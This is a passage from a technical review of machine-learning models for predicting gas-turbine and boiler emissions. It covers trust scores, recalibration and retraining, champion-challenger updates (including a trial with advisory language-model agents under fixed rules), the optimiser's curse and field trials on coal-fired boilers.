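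So both signs can respond to wear if at least one input does, but they don't show whether a particular prediction is wrong. The formula that gives 96 MW is exactly right for the fouled machine, although its inputs are just as far from the training data as those of the other two.

### One measured turbine and 56 others

In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) combined several such signs in a fleet of 57 gas turbines, only one of which had emissions data. Hackney works at Siemens Energy, which helped fund the research. The measured turbine supplied 107,936 sequences of 64 successive sensor readings, and the other 56 supplied about 1.25 million. The others also ran differently, with four of the five inputs that the paper compares averaging 0.5 to 1 standard deviation below the measured turbine's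 values and all five varying more.

The team used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. They first trained it to predict the next sensor readings on turbines without emissions data, so it would learn how the machines behave. Then they trained it on the turbine that had emissions data to predict the next NOx value as well. They repeated this with different random starts to get an ensemble.

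For each prediction, the system calculates four signals:

- **Learned confidence.** An extra output of the network estimates how accurate the NOx prediction is. During training its target is exp(−e/5), where e is the error in the original emissions units. An error of 1 gives a target of 0.82, and an error of 5 gives 0.37.
- **Predicted scatter.** Each network predicts a standard deviation along with the NOx value.
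- **Disagreement.** This is the variance of the predictions across the ensemble.
- **Distance.** The Mahalanobis distance compares the network's internal summary of the sequence with those from the training data.

A gradient-boosting model then learns to predict the size of the NOx error from the four signals, using held-back records of the measured turbine. The system converts the predicted error into a trust score from 0 to 100 and a high, medium or low rating. It also reports how many inputs were outside their training range for more than 5 percent of the sequence.

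In one example, a prediction scored 65, a medium rating. The distance was ordinary and all the inputs were in range, so a range check alone would not have flagged the prediction. The system listed moderate disagreement, moderate scatter and low confidence as the reasons for the score.

On the measured turbine, the mean absolute error was 0.202, compared with 0.313 for an ordinary gradient-boosting model. These figures are apparently in standardised units, since an error of 0.2 in the original units would correspond to a confidence of 0.96, and the average was 0.74. Potts and colleagues then kept only the predictions with the highest learned confidence:

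| Share of predictions kept | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.202 |
| 90% | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.117 |
| 10% | 0.070 |

The first two rows imply that the least confident tenth had an average error of about 0.50, seven times that of the most confident tenth. So on this machine, the network's learned confidence separated its good predictions from its bad ones. This result is for learned confidence alone, not the combined trust score.

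The evidence for the combined score is thinner. Of 6,473 predictions on the measured turbine, 6,401 had a high rating, with an average error of 0.22. The 68 with a medium rating averaged 0.77, and the four with a low rating averaged 1.11. Error rose as the rating fell, as it should, but four predictions are far too few to show what a low rating means. Potts and colleagues don't say whether the held-back records were later than the training records. A random split could make both the predictions and the confidence look better than they would in service.

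On the other 56 turbines, 45 percent of predictions were rated high, 52 percent medium and 4 percent low. The average prediction interval was nearly eight times as wide as on the measured turbine, although the standard deviations the paper gives for each rating imply only about 2.5 times. Either way, the system's predictions were more uncertain for these unfamiliar machines. Distance from the training data would have been a poor guide on its own, because low-rated predictions were on average slightly closer to that data than high-rated ones.

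Potts and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate the predictions for these turbines were. They describe the score as an estimate of reliability, calibrated on one turbine that may not represent the rest. A high rating may be a weaker sign of accuracy on the other turbines. Highly rated predictions for them had an average of one input out of range, against 0.08 on the measured turbine, and the network's error in predicting the next sensor readings was more than four times as large.

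Another weakness is that the system uses gradient boosting to convert signals into expected error, so the expected error can hardly exceed the largest error on the measured turbine. The score may correctly rank an unfamiliar turbine as doubtful but badly understate the error in its NOx figure.

### Wear that leaves the inputs unchanged

All four signals are calculated from the model's inputs, so they can't detect the hidden changes described earlier, such as a worn fuel nozzle that raises NOx while the inputs stay the same. A better network or a larger ensemble wouldn't help.

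The same happens with the imaginary turbine if air temperature is its model's only input. At 15 °C, every member of an ensemble predicts 100 MW for the fouled machine, and the distance is zero because the temperature is exactly average. The signals are at their best possible values, yet the prediction is 4 MW too high. The good record of the most confident predictions does not help either, because a machine can wear while running under the most familiar conditions.

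Trust scores can therefore help an operator choose which turbines to measure first, but a high score is a poor reason to skip a turbine. An operator with a fleet and one portable analyser could start with the turbines that have the lowest scores. Some visits should also go to the turbines that have run longest since a combustor overhaul, and some to turbines picked at random, including ones with high scores. Without the random visits, the operator would not learn how often the score is wrong. The operator also needs enough of these visits, because even if the predictions were accurate for all ten of ten randomly chosen turbines with high scores, they could still be inaccurate for as many as 26 percent of such turbines, at the 95 percent confidence level.

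## Trials of recalibrating, retraining and replacing models

When a check shows that a model has become inaccurate, engineers can correct its output, refit it on other records, or replace it. The more of the model they change, the more new measurements they need.

| Remedy | What changes | Measurements needed | Kind of change it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset or factor correction | One or two numbers | A few | A step or slow change that affects all conditions alike |
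| Refit on a moving window | The whole model | A steady supply | Slow wear |
| Just-in-time learning | A new small model for each prediction | A large library of past cases | Earlier conditions that return, as after a wash |
| Transfer learning | Part or all of a trained network | Days or weeks of records | New parts, or a similar machine |
| Full replacement | Possibly the type of model too | Enough to train and test a new model | New hardware or fuel that changes the form of the relation |

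### Correcting the output

In the audit example, where the model read 37 ppm and the stack emitted 40, adding 3 ppm would have worked as well as multiplying by 1.081. But when the model reads 20 ppm, adding gives 23 ppm and multiplying gives 21.6. Only a measurement at a second load can show which correction is more accurate.

*Emission monitoring system*, a patent first filed in 1995, sets out an early rule for plants that have both an analyser and a model:

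1. Feed the analyser gas of a known concentration. If its reading is too far off, repair the analyser and leave the model alone.
2. If the analyser is accurate, compare its past readings with the model's predictions for the same times.
3. If the difference exceeds a large threshold, take the model out of service and retrain it.
4. If the difference exceeds only a smaller threshold, add a constant to the model's output.

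Checking the analyser first is sensible, and so is trying the simpler correction before retraining. But the size of an error is a poor guide to the remedy it needs, and a plot of the residuals against load would be a better one. If retuned burners raised emissions by 10 ppm at every load, adding a constant to the model's predictions would correct the error completely. A constant could not correct a model that predicts 3 ppm too high at low load and 3 ppm too low at full load, even though its error is smaller.

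Engineers can also correct a model's inputs. Zinage, Meckl and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian Calibration of Engine-out NOx Models for Engine-to-Engine Transferability*, trained a model on one diesel engine and applied it to three others of the same type. They assumed that each engine's sensors had constant offsets, tried 10,000 random combinations of offsets, and kept the 5 percent or so that gave the most realistic spread of NOx values. This took 200 seconds of measurements from a test cycle with changing loads, or 450 seconds from a steadier one. On the rest of each cycle, the root mean square error fell by 58 to 66 percent in the first and by 21 to 31 percent in the second.

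Zinage and colleagues say they wanted offsets that improve the predictions, whether or not they match the true sensor errors. An offset can therefore compensate for wear as well as a faulty thermometer, so it is unsuitable for recalibrating the thermometer. They also tested the correction on data from the same cycle they used to derive it, so the test doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

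*Monitoring Chemical Processes Using Judicious Fusion of Multi-Rate Sensor Data* reports a longer record from a chemical plant, where a model predicted an impurity from nine process readings and the laboratory measured it every 12 hours. Without updates, the residuals passed their limit after about 4,000 hours. The engineers then updated only the averages and variances that the model uses to scale its data, which shifts and stretches the predictions. With these updates, the residuals were still within the limit at about 4,700 hours, when an alarm on the inputs went off. The updates therefore extended the model's useful life, though the record doesn't show whether wear caused the drift.

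### Recent records or similar ones

A moving-window model learns only from the latest records. As each new record arrives, the algorithm adds it, drops the oldest and refits the model. Full-history retraining, as *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls the alternative, keeps every record, so the model describes a machine in average condition. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) advises making the window as long as the period over which one relation holds. For a machine that wears steadily, no relation holds for long, so the window length is a compromise between having too few records and including records that are too old.

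Suppose the imaginary turbine loses 1 MW a month at 15 °C, and a wash every four months restores it to 100 MW. The model uses a two-month window. Just before the wash, output has fallen from 98 to 96 MW within the window, so the model predicts 97 MW, which is 1 MW too high. Just after the wash it still predicts 97 MW, which is now 3 MW too low. A month later, half the window is still from before the wash, and the prediction of 98 MW is 1 MW too low. A model of the clean machine, never updated, would have correctly predicted 100 MW just after the wash.

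The moving window no longer contains any records of the clean machine because they are all more than two months old. The simplest remedy is to save the model or correction that worked just after the last wash and restore it after the next one. The long-term memory in GE's online ensemble was meant to solve the same problem.

Just-in-time learning trains a model on records similar to the current conditions instead of on recent ones. *Prediction of NOx Emissions in Thermal Power Plants* (He and Ding, 2024) applied it to a 1,030 MW coal-fired unit. For each prediction, the method compares the current inputs with those of every stored record, and each record's NOx with the average NOx measured recently. It trains a random forest on the most similar records, uses it for that prediction and then discards it.

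Comparing outputs as well as inputs, as in GE's ensemble, helps to separate records of a clean machine from those of a dirty one, but it requires the analyser to keep running.

| Random forest | Root mean square error (mg/m³) |
|---|---|
| Trained once | 4.01 |
| Refitted on a moving window | 7.63 |
| Just-in-time, similar inputs only | 3.87 |
| Just-in-time, He and Ding's full method | 3.70 |

He and Ding conclude that their method suits long-term use, but their data cover only 72 hours, in which a boiler hardly wears. They also chose the training records at random, so the forest trained once had learned from all three days, including hours later than many of its test records, while the moving window kept only recent records. The test shows that discarding useful records makes predictions less accurate, but it can't show which method would be more accurate after a year.

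Several sources recommend just-in-time learning for sudden changes. *A Novel Just-in-Time Learning Strategy for Soft Sensing with Improved Similarity Measure* argues that moving windows can follow slow changes but not abrupt ones. Just-in-time learning, however, needs a library of past cases that includes the new condition. It can therefore help after a wash, which brings back a condition much like an earlier one, but not after a burner is redesigned, because there are no past cases to draw on. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (2025), on cell cultures, warns that accuracy may decline if nobody updates the library as raw materials and operating conditions change.

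The way engineers refresh the data also matters. In the 1995 patent, each new record replaces the old one for the same operating state, and records of unfamiliar states go into a separate store. This keeps the data current without losing records of rare loads. But the patent defines an operating state by control settings and sensor readings, which may be the same for a clean and a dirty machine. A record from the dirty machine could then overwrite the only record of the clean one. Adding hours since the last wash to the definition would prevent this.

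### Adapting a trained network

Transfer learning adjusts a network already trained on older records, or on another machine's, using a smaller set of new records. *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) recommends it after an oil refill or a component replacement, when too few records of the changed machine exist to train a model from scratch.

Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model*, tested model updating on data from a 660 MW power plant. Their networks predicted the pressure drop of the flue gas across an air preheater, a heat exchanger that gradually collects soot. They trained one network on two five-day batches of January data and another on two eight-day batches. An update was due when a network's average daily error exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row. Both networks reached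 this point between 7 and 10 April.

The researchers then retrained each network on the batch where it had failed and the one before. They compared adjusting only the last layer, adjusting all layers, and combining several networks in an ensemble. The table gives root mean square errors, apparently in scaled units.

| | Five-day batches | Eight-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, January | 0.0381 | 0.0385 |
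| Last layer adjusted, rest of April | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| All layers adjusted, rest of April | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Ensemble, rest of April | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

Ashraf and colleagues write that the ensemble was the most accurate for five-day batches, but in their figures adjusting the last layer did better. With about ten days of new data, changing a few of the network's parameters worked better, while about sixteen days were enough to adjust them all. In both cases, the best method brought the error back to roughly its January level.

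This is one failure at one plant, however, and soot may not have caused it. The temperature of the incoming air changed more than any other input between January and April, so the shift in inputs from winter to spring may have caused much of the problem. The plant data were also averaged over ten minutes in January and eight in April. A network trained on a whole year of data might not have needed the update.

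Transfer learning still needs some measurements of the quantity the model predicts. In the fleet of 57 gas turbines that Potts and colleagues studied, the network gives each turbine its own adjustable numbers to describe how it differs from the others. For the 56 turbines without emissions data, the network can learn these numbers only from sensor readings, so they can't reflect wear that changes only the emissions.

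### When an update makes the model worse

An update fits the model to the latest measurements, including any error in them. If an analyser reads 3 ppm low and the plant corrects the model to match, the model will also be 3 ppm low. The residual then returns to zero and can no longer reveal the fault. The patent's gas test guards against this at plants with an analyser. At other plants, engineers should check the reference instrument before they change the model.

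Updating a model can hide a developing fault in the same way. *Staying Alive* (2025) tested a neural network under known faults. A valve leak raised its mean squared error to 1.08, compared with 0.20 on the validation data, and continual fine-tuning brought it back to 0.20. This is a success if the network only has to predict the plant's behaviour, but operators who use the residual to find leaks would no longer be able to detect this one.

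EPRI (2022), the US electricity industry's research institute, reported that more than 90 percent of alarms from pattern-recognition systems on gas turbines end with the model being retrained. Many of these alarms probably have harmless causes, such as a change in operation, but a crew used to retraining after alarms may also do so when the cause is a cracked part.

The delay that Tveten and Stakkeland built into their corrections for ship motors protects only against faults that develop within hours. They also suggest limiting the size of the correction, which would help with slower faults. The limit should apply to the total correction since the last overhaul, because four monthly corrections of −1 MW each can look like routine model maintenance even though the machine has lost 4 MW. An engineer can track the total by running the original model alongside the updated one.

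Updates can also fail because the new records are too few or too alike. Zinage and colleagues left data from the engines' warm-up out of their correction because some sensors behaved differently then. This made errors on later data 14 to 25 percent lower than when the warm-up was included.

Even good data can be too narrow. Suppose engineers refit the straight-line model of the imaginary turbine, now 4 MW below its clean output, on 168 hourly records from one mild week. The temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C around 15 °C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 MW. The standard error of the fitted slope is

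2 / (1 × √168) = 0.15 MW per degree

At 30 °C, 15 degrees from the average, this becomes an uncertainty of 2.3 MW. Keeping the old slope and subtracting 4 MW gives an error of only about 0.4 MW at that temperature. This simple correction has a slightly wrong form, but one week of data is enough to estimate it.

*Trimming the Risk* (2024), on cameras that inspect products in factories, recommends two precautions that would also help here. The system first filters out new records that are probably mislabelled or very unlike the original data. It then tests the updated model on a mixture of recent and original records, to catch any loss of accuracy on the original data. Only 8 percent of the wrongly labelled images got through the filter, and accuracy on production data rose by up to 14 percent. For a turbine, though, a strict filter could also reject the first records after a wash or an overhaul,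 which are the most useful for updating the model.

### Champions and challengers

Engineers can leave the model in service (the champion) unchanged while they train a possible replacement (a challenger) in the background, then compare the two. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) reports a detailed trial of this method on an experimental loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor.

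The loop records heater power, temperatures, pressures and flow rates once a second. A model takes the last 60 seconds of 105 readings and predicts 77 of them for the next 10 seconds. Lim and colleagues compared seven types of model on 8,410 records of normal running, power reductions and a simulated loss of electricity. The most accurate became the first champion. It was a Fourier neural operator, a network that works partly with the frequencies in its input.

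They then ran it on two experiments outside its training range. In one, a heat pipe carried extra heat away from the upper part of the reactor. In the other, the hardware was unchanged but the power and flow followed a new schedule. The same fixed rules governed every update:

1. **Triggers.** A mean absolute error of 5 or more counts as a warning, and 8 or more as critical. Four warnings in a row allow fine-tuning of the champion. Two critical errors in a row, or eight warnings with evidence of drift, allow the training of challengers.
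2. **Cooldowns.** After fine-tuning, the system waits four evaluation periods before it intervenes again. It waits six after retraining and twelve after a failed fine-tuning, so that the effect of one change is visible before the next.
3. **Limits on change.** The system moves a fine-tuned network's numbers 35 percent of the way back to their old values, and rejects the update if the output has shifted too far. It also cuts off predictions that are far outside the range of the training records.
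4. **Promotion.** A challenger runs against the champion for two periods. It has to lower the mean absolute error by at least 0.02 without worsening the root mean square error, the largest errors, or the share of warnings or cut-off predictions.
5. **Rollback.** If a model produces invalid numbers, or if the system has to cut off more than 2 percent of its predictions, the last stable champion returns.

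The required gain of 0.02 is tiny compared with an error of 5 or more, and a challenger could achieve it by luck in two periods. The conditions on the largest errors are therefore important. A challenger that halves most errors but occasionally fails badly should not pass.

In some runs, language models gave advice under these rules. In the fullest version, five agents had separate jobs: summarising the errors, suggesting causes, proposing updates, looking for risks, and combining the advice. They could choose which types of challenger to try first and could veto an update, but they couldn't promote a model that had failed the fixed tests.

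| How the model changed | Mean absolute error | Predictions with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Fixed rules only | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Background retraining on a schedule | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| One agent, consulted at selected points | 6.24 | 43.5% |
| One agent, consulted at most decisions | 6.39 | 45.8% |
| Five agents, consulted at selected points | 6.34 | 45.1% |
| Five agents, consulted at every step, plus background retraining | 5.72 | 35.8% |

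Background retraining alone hardly helped, while the fullest version lowered the error by 19 percent. In its six runs, the fullest version promoted challengers 13 times. Eight of the new champions were graph neural networks, which represent the connections between parts of the plant, and five were transformers. In one run with the heat pipe, a transformer lowered the error in the promotion test from 8.60 to 5.64, and a graph network later lowered it from 4.74 to 3.16. These results support switching to a different type of model, not just refitting the old one, when new hardware has changed how the plant's readings depend on one another.

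The final champions were more accurate than the first under the old conditions, with an average error of 1.96 on the original records, compared with 2.91. However, the challengers had trained on a mixture of new and original records, so this was partly a test on their own training data.

It is less clear that the agents caused the improvement. Each version ran on only two experiments, with three random starting points for each. The frozen model has no random element once trained, so the spread in its results implies an error of roughly 10 in one experiment and 4 in the other, and its average combines a severe failure with a mild one. The fullest version was better than the frozen model by more than the estimated uncertainty, but the adaptive versions' uncertainty intervals overlapped. Consulting the single agent more often made the result slightly worse. The best version also combined constant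 advice with background retraining, and no version made equally frequent attempts without language models.

The error score averages temperatures, pressures and flows in their physical units, so readings with large numerical values can dominate it. The root mean square error fell by only 6 percent, from 35.4 to 33.2, so many of the worst errors remained. Lim and colleagues say these were mostly in flow rates and related readings.

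The trial also provides little evidence about wear. New hardware and a new schedule caused the shifts, and each experiment lasted less than an hour if successive predictions were a second apart. The system received the true values about ten seconds after each prediction. The rules for cooldowns, promotion and rollback would still make sense for a turbine, but their settings would have to be very different, since four warnings in a row would take a year with quarterly stack tests.

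### On a schedule or after an alarm

Tveten and Stakkeland think retraining at fixed intervals is probably the most common practice in industry. They criticise it because a change can go uncorrected until the next scheduled retraining, and the training window may mix records from before and after the change. Retraining after an alarm seems more economical, but it depends on a good alarm.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two in 3,933 computer runs. In the main test, models sorted artificial records into two classes. The relation changed halfway through the stream of 10,000 records, and a model could be retrained only 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows the percentage of records the models got right after the change when they stayed frozen between retrainings.

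| When the model retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a drift detector (ADWIN) went off | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best for sudden and gradual changes. Noise often triggered the error thresholds, and when retraining was quick, they used up the whole retraining allowance before the real change. The drift detector missed most gradual changes. For recurring changes, the alarms did slightly better than the schedule, but the difference could be due to chance.

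These results depend heavily on the fixed allowance, whereas a plant that has wasted a retraining on a false alarm can usually retrain again. Dasari also assumed that the correct answer arrives after every prediction. The choice of policy hardly mattered if the model also learned a little from each record. Dasari considered data from a wind farm and pumps but rejected both as unsuitable, so the comparison includes no industrial machine.

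One finding does apply to plants. If retraining takes longer than the interval between scheduled updates, some updates are missed because the previous one is still in progress. In Dasari's runs, a delay of 520 records with updates scheduled every 500 halved the number of updates. A plant that plans quarterly updates but takes four months to test and approve each one will complete only two a year.

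*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of the errors it would prevent. At a power plant, computing is a minor cost. Ashraf and colleagues needed less than 20 minutes to tune and train their original network on sixteen days of data. Stack measurements, engineers' time and approval cost far more. It therefore makes sense to make small corrections often where measurements are free, as for electric power, and to make few but well-tested updates where each measurement needs a crew.

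Unlike in Dasari's artificial streams, the operator of a turbine knows when many of the changes happened, and can check the model after every wash, overhaul, burner adjustment or sensor replacement without waiting for an alarm. The operator would still need to check it every few months for slow wear and unrecorded changes.

### Frequent updates and the need for audits

Under the US rules, certification of a model that reports emissions applies to one fixed version. If the plant retrains the model every week, the version in use a year later may be fifty updates away from the one that passed, and the certificate is then little evidence of how well it works. Large changes might also require recertification.

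Keeping the model fixed makes its errors easier to interpret. If an unchanged model's predictions are 2 ppm too low at one audit and 4 ppm too low at the next, something in the plant, its fuel or its instruments has probably changed. If engineers retrained the model in between, the cause could also be the new training data. But a model known to predict 4 ppm too low is of little use for recording emissions.

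Keeping the correction separate from the model avoids most of this conflict. The plant leaves the certified model unchanged and stores each offset or factor with its date, the measurements behind it and the name of the person who approved it. An auditor can then remove the correction and see how far the original model has drifted. For larger updates, a good example is the log that Lim and colleagues kept of every decision, model version, promotion, veto and rollback, which lets someone later trace which model made a given prediction.

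Where a model has replaced the analyser, frequent retraining is impossible. A quarterly audit may supply three measurements, which are enough to set a new offset but too few to refit even a small network. To retrain a network or properly test a possible replacement, the plant would have to bring back an analyser for several weeks and run the turbine across its normal range of loads.

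## When the model guides the controls

An error of 5 mg/m³ in a model that only monitors a turbine puts a wrong number in the plant's records. If the model also helps to set the fuel, air or load, the same error can lead to settings that may make the turbine emit more, waste fuel or wear faster. Settings chosen with the model's help also change the records that engineers later use to retrain it.

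The risk depends on how much the model is allowed to do. In advisory use, it recommends settings and operators decide whether to follow them. In supervisory control, software changes the targets, or set points, of the plant's existing controllers within fixed limits, and those controllers still move the valves. In direct control, the model's output goes straight to a valve or an injector. The same software can often work in more than one of these modes. *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* describes a system for coal-fired boilers that could either show its recommended set points to the operator or apply them automatically.

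An operator may notice odd advice, but software that adjusts a burner every few seconds will repeat a mistake until a measurement, a limit or a person stops it.

### Why an optimiser finds the model's errors

An optimiser is a program that tries many settings on the model and picks the one with the best prediction. Suppose a turbine emits 30 mg/m³ of NOx at each of ten settings, and the model's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 mg/m³. Its ten predictions might be 31.2, 28.9, 30.4, 26.8, 32.1, 29.5, 30.9, 33.0, 28.1 and 29.1. They average 30, so the model looks unbiased, but the optimiser picks the setting with a prediction of 26.8, and the turbine still emits 30 after the plant switches to it.

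The lowest of ten such predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low, or 3.1 mg/m³ here. The imaginary gain grows with the number of settings the optimiser tries:

| Settings tried | Average apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 mg/m³ | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 mg/m³ | 0 |
| 100 | 5.0 mg/m³ | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 mg/m³ | 0 |

Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it can occur even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. *WingBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that design aircraft wings, reports that its model's errors are largest far from the training data, which is where optimisation pushes the design. The example above is therefore a mild case, because it gives every setting the same error.

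Wear can make the optimiser's curse worse, depending on the kind of error it causes. If wear raises the standard deviation of the errors from 2 to 4 mg/m³, the apparent gain from choosing among ten settings doubles to 6.2 mg/m³. If it makes all ten predictions 5 mg/m³ too low, the optimiser's choice doesn't change. A constant offset may therefore be harmless in an optimiser, though it is a serious fault in an emissions report. The curse also nearly disappears when one setting really is much better than the rest, because the optimiser then finds it despite the errors.

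One remedy is to score each setting cautiously. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) trains an ensemble and ranks candidates by one of its more pessimistic predictions instead of the average. Suppose five models predict 18, 23, 25, 27 and 31 mg/m³ for an unfamiliar setting, and 25, 25, 26, 26 and 26 for a familiar one. Ranking by the average would select the unfamiliar setting (24.8 against 25.6), but ranking by the second-highest prediction would select the familiar one (26 against 27). This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong, and they may all agree if wear has changed the plant but not their inputs.

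The more reliable remedy is to measure the emissions at the chosen setting. A plant that has replaced its analyser with a model can't do this without bringing an analyser back. Its optimiser would favour settings at which the model underestimates emissions, and the plant would report those underestimates. A plant should therefore not optimise its settings against the model it uses for reporting unless it also measures emissions independently.

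### Recommended settings for the Turkish turbine

Zheng and Rezazadeh used the network they had trained on rows from all five years of the Turkish record to look for the input values with the lowest predicted NOx. The minimum was about 22.3 mg/m³, and they present the input values that produced it as optimal settings for the plant.

The lowest NOx value in the record is about 26 mg/m³, so the network predicts a result that the turbine didn't achieve in any of 36,733 recorded hours. Model error could easily explain the whole difference, because the prediction is less than 4 mg/m³ below the lowest measurement and the network's root mean square error on its test rows was 5 mg/m³. It is also possible in principle that a better setting exists than any the operators tried.

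Operators also can't freely set most of the nine inputs. Three describe the weather, and the energy output depends largely on demand from the grid. NOx was lower on warm days in this record, but an operator can't control the air temperature. The pressure drop across the air filter depends partly on how dirty the filter is. The pressures at the compressor outlet and the exhaust result from how the turbine is running, and each had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the energy output. An optimiser that varies such inputs separately can choose a combination that the turbine can't produce.

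Mixing the years adds another problem, because the two pressures may have indicated the plant's condition to the network. An optimiser free to choose both pressures could then select the condition with the lowest NOx as if it were a setting. It is unknown whether this happened here, but exhaust pressure was among the network's more important inputs.

Zheng and Rezazadeh did not try the settings on the turbine. A useful test would hold the weather and load at their current values, vary only what the operator can control, and stay close to combinations that have occurred since the last overhaul. The record lacks obvious settings to vary, such as the division of fuel between burners.

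### How control distorts the training data

Once a model guides the plant, the new records come mostly from settings that the model rates well. If it wrongly predicts low emissions at some setting, the optimiser will try that setting and the analyser will reveal the error. If it wrongly predicts high emissions, the optimiser will avoid the setting, and retraining won't correct the error because the new records contain no examples of that setting.

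Control can also make a variable appear to have the opposite effect from its real one. Suppose each extra percentage point of oxygen in a boiler's flue gas adds 9 mg/m³ of NOx, and wear adds 3 mg/m³ a month. To compensate, the controller cuts oxygen by 0.3 points a month, which removes 2.7 mg/m³. The records then show oxygen falling by 0.3 points a month while NOx rises by 0.3 mg/m³. A model fitted to these two quantities predicts that each extra point of oxygen lowers NOx by 1 mg/m³. An optimiser using this model to reduce NOx would add oxygen and increase emissions.

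Small deliberate changes to the controls can prevent this. Wear hardly changes over a few hours, so if the operator varies the oxygen during that time, its true effect becomes visible. GE Vernova's *The Benefit of AI/ML Solutions for Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Efficiency* describes such a step in the company's tuning software, which first runs a "Learning Mode" to map how the turbine responds, then trains a neural network on the results. The map goes out of date as the turbine wears, so the operator needs to repeat some of these changes later.

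### Correct prediction, wrong setting

A plant with an analyser can continuously correct a model's predictions by adding the latest residual to them. This removes a constant error, but the optimiser may still choose the wrong setting.

Suppose u is the percentage of fuel that goes to one group of burners. Engineers fitted a model when the burners were new, and the burners have since worn:

model = 20 + 2(u − 10)²

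true emissions = 25 + 2(u − 12)²

The optimiser picks u = 10, where the model predicts 20 mg/m³ but the analyser measures 33. The correction adds 13 mg/m³ to every prediction. This reduces the residual at u = 10 to zero, but the lowest point of the corrected model is still at u = 10. The plant continues to emit 33 mg/m³ when it could emit 25 at u = 12. A monitoring system that checks only the residuals would not detect the problem.

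To find the best setting, the model must correctly predict how emissions change with u. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) states the general rule that a model must accurately predict the conditions that define the optimum. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) explains that refitting the model's parameters can achieve this only if some set of values puts the model's optimum where the plant's is. In the example, no value of the constant 20 would do so, because the 10 is the number that needs to change.

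A method called modifier adaptation corrects the slope as well as the level. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) describes it as a series of local corrections to a model that remains wrong overall. In the example it works like this:

1. Measure the emissions at the current setting, u = 10. The result is 33 mg/m³.
2. Move to u = 10.5 and measure again. The result is 29.5 mg/m³.
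3. Calculate the slope: (29.5 − 33) / 0.5 = −7 mg/m³ per percentage point. The model's slope at u = 10 is zero.
4. Add the missing level and slope to the model, which becomes 33 + 2(u − 10)² − 7(u − 10).
5. Move to the new minimum, u = 11.75, where the true emissions are 25.1 mg/m³.

The same method corrects predictions of quantities that the plant must keep within limits. According to *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021), without such corrections a mismatch between model and plant leads to a worse operating point and may push those quantities past their limits.

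Noise makes the slope hard to measure. If each reading has a standard deviation of 2 mg/m³, the slope in step 3 has a standard error of 5.7, nearly as large as the slope itself. Averaging 100 independent readings at each setting would reduce this to 0.57. Collecting that many readings takes a reasonable time with an analyser but too long with quarterly stack tests.

### Trials on coal-fired boilers

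There is older and more extensive evidence from working coal-fired boilers than from working turbines. *New predictive dynamic controller reduces NOX while improving efficiency* (Cowder, Hilty and colleagues, 2000) describes automatic NOx control at two US coal stations, Keystone and Conemaugh. The software used model predictive control, in which a model predicts the effects of possible moves over the near future and the controller applies the best first move, then repeats the calculation. Updating the model as the plant wears is also an old idea. *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance* describes a boiler optimiser that retrained online to allow for wear and maintenance.

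In 2004 the US Department of Energy began co-funding a trial on three coal-fired units of about 590 MW each at Baldwin, Illinois. James, McDermott and colleagues (2008) report the results in *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex*. Neural networks predicted NOx and fuel use, and an optimiser adjusted the distribution of fuel and air in small steps. NOx fell by 12 to 14 percent, against a target of 5 percent. Fuel use per unit of electricity improved by about 0.7 percent, against a target of 1.5 percent. James and colleagues attribute this shortfall mainly to giving NOx and stable combustion priority.

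James and colleagues write that plant changes can make an initial model obsolete "in weeks". Their system therefore trained competing networks on new data and used those that best predicted the latest records. They write from direct experience, but their report comes from NeuCo, which sells the software and had an interest in showing that plants need continuous model updates.

The gains are also hard to attribute. James and colleagues compared periods with and without optimisation, then used a model to adjust for other influences. They admit that the simple comparison can't always show whether the optimiser caused a difference. The coal got worse during the project, which may have hidden some of the gain. One unit also got another layer of NOx-removing catalyst in 2005, which could have lowered emissions at the stack, though not in the furnace. The trial shows that a learned optimiser can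 run for years on a changing plant, but not how much of the change was wear.

*Sustainable NOx emission reduction at a coal-fired power station* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2019) reports two years of automatic control at a 490 MW unit. NOx fell by 22.5 percent, and by the end the system was in service 86 percent of the time. The paper attributes the "mixed success" of earlier systems partly to models that became less accurate. A later summary, *Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2020), describes how the system adjusted more than 80 variables and used expert rules to handle adverse conditions. The high share of time in service is encouraging, because operators tend to switch off a system they don't trust. However, neither summary gives the model's error over time, so we can't tell whether the system lasted because of retraining, the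 expert rules or slow wear.

The Chinese system DeepThermal used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high score. Letting such a program experiment on a power station would be dangerous, so Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained it on one to two years of records and on a simulator fitted to them. Combustion efficiency counted for 80 percent of the score and reducing NOx for 20 percent.

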